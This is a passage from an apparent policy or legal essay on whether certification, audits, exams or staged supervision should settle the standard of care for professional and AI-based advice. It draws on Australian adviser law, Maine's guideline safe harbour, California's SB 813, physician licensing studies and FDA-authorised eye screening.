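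In December 2024 the government agreed to remove the steps. The Australian Treasury (2024) wanted a duty focused on outcomes instead of process. The minister's complaint was almost the opposite of Hayne's. He said that advisers had come to read the steps as requiring comprehensive advice every time, which made it hard to help a client with a single question (Money Management, *Jones announces further details on DBFO*).

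The government retreated in August 2026, when Australian Treasury's *Protecting Consumers and the Promise of Superannuation in an Evolving Financial Ecosystem* (2026) announced that the duty and the steps would stay, except for the broadest step. *Treasury unveils measured policy responses to Shield and First Guardian collapses* (Soljo, Nikoloudis and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the open-ended step (g) and points out that advisers also struggle with the steps on identifying relevant circumstances and making inquiries. A committee of the Parliament of Australia had examined an earlier proposal to drop the same "catch-all". No draft bill seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

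Without step (g), advisers would know better what they have to prove and could more easily advise on a single topic. But step (g) is the only step that covers precautions the drafters did not think of. Without it, an adviser who noticed something odd that the other steps did not cover could ignore it and keep her defence, although she might still breach section 961G if the advice was inappropriate.

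### Maine's guidelines

Maine tried a safe harbour for doctors in the 1990s. Its legislature let doctors in four specialties (anaesthesia, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology) join a programme with about twenty clinical guidelines of its own. One guideline covered when an injured patient needs an X-ray of the neck. A participating doctor could defend a malpractice claim by proving that he had followed the relevant guideline. The patient could not use the guideline against the doctor unless the doctor raised it first.

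Most eligible doctors joined, but the defence had very little effect. Accounts of the trial include only one case in which a doctor used it, and the state's insurance regulator later found no measurable change in claims, settlements or premiums. One likely reason is that a doctor who had followed an accepted guideline already had good evidence of reasonable care. Another is that patients often sue over things that a short guideline does not settle, such as whether the doctor examined them properly.

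The trial is therefore poor evidence about whether a safe harbour makes care better or worse, but it does suggest that guidelines precise enough to serve as a defence may cover few of the cases that reach court. Like Australian advisers, who have to prove the steps they took, Maine's doctors had to prove that they had followed the guideline with the patient who was suing, so passing an examination on the guidelines would not have helped them.

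### What California decided

California's legislature considered all three effects before it passed SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have let a private body approved by the state's attorney general certify an AI model or application. If a certified system then injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence to liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes this as "civil immunity".

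A later version reduced the protection to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The final law includes neither the original protection nor the presumption. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." Failure to meet one of these standards does not by itself make a company liable, so the law does not treat that failure as negligence per se.

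Even as evidence, an audit may reveal little about the advice an AI system gives. The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. An earlier draft also included an assessment of whether the AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. An auditor could now find a company's controls satisfactory without reading a single conversation with a client. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

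How much weight courts will give an audit is uncertain. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the liability clause unclear but suggests that an audit could count in a company's favour. BSA, a trade association for software companies, opposed the bill partly because it gave undefined standards weight in lawsuits and might lead courts to expect audits that are meant to be voluntary. The second worry is reasonable, since the patient's lawyer can ask why a company that could have had an audit chose not to. The law gives the state until 2028 to publish its criteria for approved auditors, and an executive order that Newsom signed nine days later sets an earlier deadline of May 2027, so courts probably won't see such an audit for some time.

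### Examinations and the rest of a licence

A developer can object that professionals enter practice by passing examinations. Many exam questions have fixed answers, and nobody demands proof beforehand that a new doctor will act reasonably with every patient. If a good score is enough to let a person advise the public, rejecting a machine with a good score looks like prejudice.

Examination results predict later conduct to some extent. Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec (*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities*, 2007). The examination used actors as patients and scored communication separately. By 2005, about one in six of the doctors had received at least one complaint that the regulator investigated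 and considered valid.

Doctors who had communicated badly with the actors received more of these complaints. A communication score two standard deviations lower, roughly the gap between a strong candidate and a weak one, was associated with 1.17 more valid complaints per 100 doctors per year. This was a 38% increase, which implies a rise from about 3.1 to 4.3. The communication score still predicted complaints after the researchers adjusted for written examination scores.

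This is good evidence that examiners measure something real, but the examination predicts complaints only modestly. Even at the higher rate, a doctor would receive a valid complaint only about once in 23 years. Complaints also leave out cases like that of Ben's lucky client. However, the study included only licensed doctors, so it could not show how much harm the examination prevented by keeping out the weakest candidates.

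The result supports examinations with actors more than fixed test cases, and it may not apply to AI systems. A candidate who questions an actor well has usually learned to do so with real patients, and she will bring the same habits to work. A model can give correct answers about ketoacidosis and still fail to check whether a vomiting man has diabetes. To justify applying the result to AI systems, researchers would have to follow tested systems into use and count the valid complaints, as Tamblyn and colleagues did for doctors.

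Licensing bodies also require much more than an examination. A British medical graduate works under supervision for a year before full registration, then trains for several more years to become a general practitioner. She must then revalidate every five years, using evidence from annual appraisals, and can be disciplined or sued throughout. English solicitors need two years of qualifying work experience as well as their examinations. Canada dropped its clinical skills examination in 2021, after the pandemic had disrupted it, and continued to license doctors on the basis of a written examination and supervised training.

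The objection is still partly right, because passing a test may well be a sensible condition for letting an AI system start work, as it is for a person. But holding a licence has never settled whether a particular piece of advice was careful.

### Staged authority

Medical training offers a better model for AI than an examination alone. The Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed in 2005 that supervisors decide task by task how far to trust a trainee. A trainee might do routine blood-pressure checks alone but have a senior doctor beside her for a lumbar puncture. Her supervisors give her more independence after watching her do the task with real patients.

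A regulator could treat an AI system the same way, by allowing it one task under full human review, reducing the review as evidence accumulates, and restoring full review if results get worse. Utah's prescribing pilot follows roughly this plan. Unlike a test passed before launch, staged authority provides evidence from real clients and lets a doctor stop a bad decision during the early stages. But the regulator has to specify what would justify the next stage, and reviewers can become less attentive as they see more correct decisions.

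In his October 2026 work on conformance, deVadoss proposes a certificate suited to the later stages. The company would file a record of the exact system, its mix of cases and its permitted failure rate, along with an expiry date, a monitoring method and a fallback, such as passing every case to a doctor. The fallback would take over if monitoring raised an alarm, the company changed the system or the record expired. He compares this to an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, which stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

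His simulations show that monitoring works well for sudden, large failures. In one set, a system's failure rate rose from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 cases, and the monitor raised an alarm every time, after an average of 55 further cases. When the rate rose only to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in 45% of the simulations, after an average of 490 cases. A system's failure rate could therefore quadruple and, more often than not, the company would keep operating it for a thousand cases without an alarm. The simulations also assume that somebody recognises each failure correctly and at once, but a patient's kidney damage may take weeks to appear.

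Switching the system off has drawbacks too. If the system fails 8% of clients and human advisers fail 1%, replacing it with humans prevents seven failures per hundred clients. deVadoss calculates that this is worthwhile only if using a human costs less, per client, than 7% of the cost of a failure. A regulator who counts only the system's failures will always prefer to withdraw it, even if many of its users then wait weeks for a doctor or get no advice.

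deVadoss also wants the record to have legal force. If a regulation required companies to file one, he argues, a company that kept operating after the expiry date or an alarm would be negligent per se. A court would not have to ask whether continuing was reasonable.

Courts might accept this more readily for an ignored alarm than for a missed date. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who was practising medicine without a licence. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not show that he had treated her carelessly, and she still had to prove that he had. The state legislature later changed this rule. An expired record resembles a missing licence because the system may have been working as well as it did before the record expired, whereas an alarm is evidence that the system was working less well.

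Complying with the record would be less decisive than breaching it. Under the general rule on statutes, a company that operated within its dates and below its permitted failure rate would have evidence of care, but an injured client could still show that the company should have done more. deVadoss' proposal would make some claims easier to win without making a company immune from liability because its system was certified. This seems right, since a company that ignores its own alarm has had a warning that its client never received.

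Kierans and colleagues suggest a stronger reward for certification. They propose that a federal body certify AI developers' safety practices, with liability caps as a possible incentive. Their precedent is America's nuclear power industry, where a 1957 law caps operators' liability for accidents. They are concerned with catastrophic risks, not individual advice. A cap also only limits how much of the loss the company pays, and does not establish whether anyone was careful.

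### Tasks narrow enough to certify

A regulator could reasonably certify a system for a task if competent practitioners agree on the answer, the system can get the facts from reliable records or measurements, and the client's preferences do not change the result. Calculating the deadline for an injury claim from a verified accident date and date of birth comes close to meeting these conditions, if the system refers unusual claims to a solicitor. Telling someone whether she can still sue fails the second condition, because somebody first has to find out what happened to her. Choosing between a caesarean and a vaginal birth fails the third, because the patient's preferences can change the answer.

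In 2018 the US FDA authorised IDx-DR for one narrow task, which is to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting the images. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to screen again in a year. Its developers had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where ordinary clinic staff took the photographs. It detected about 87% of the patients with disease serious enough to refer and cleared about 90% of the others. Because the trial took place in the setting where clinics would use the system, it was much stronger evidence than a score on stored images would have been.

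Legislators could go further and declare that a clinic meets the standard of care whenever it uses such a system and follows the result. Australian law has a comparable rule for simple products, under which an adviser who deals only with general insurance has to prove only steps (a) to (c). Such a rule might be good policy for eye screening, since many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations and a clinic that feared lawsuits might not offer the service.

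A law that treated passing the test as meeting the standard would replace the reasonable-practitioner standard for that task, not show that anyone had met it. Of every 100 patients with referable disease, about 13 would be told to come back in a year. Any competent specialist might have seen the disease in some of their photographs. Under the existing standard, a court could ask whether the clinic or the developer should have caught it. Under the new rule, the court would have to treat that question as settled by a certificate issued before the patient was seen.

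Whether to accept that depends on how many people the screening would help and who should bear the losses from its mistakes. A legislature is better placed to decide this than a test developer. It could protect the clinic and still compensate the patients. The United States has done this for vaccines since 1988, with a fund that pays people for certain injuries without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless.
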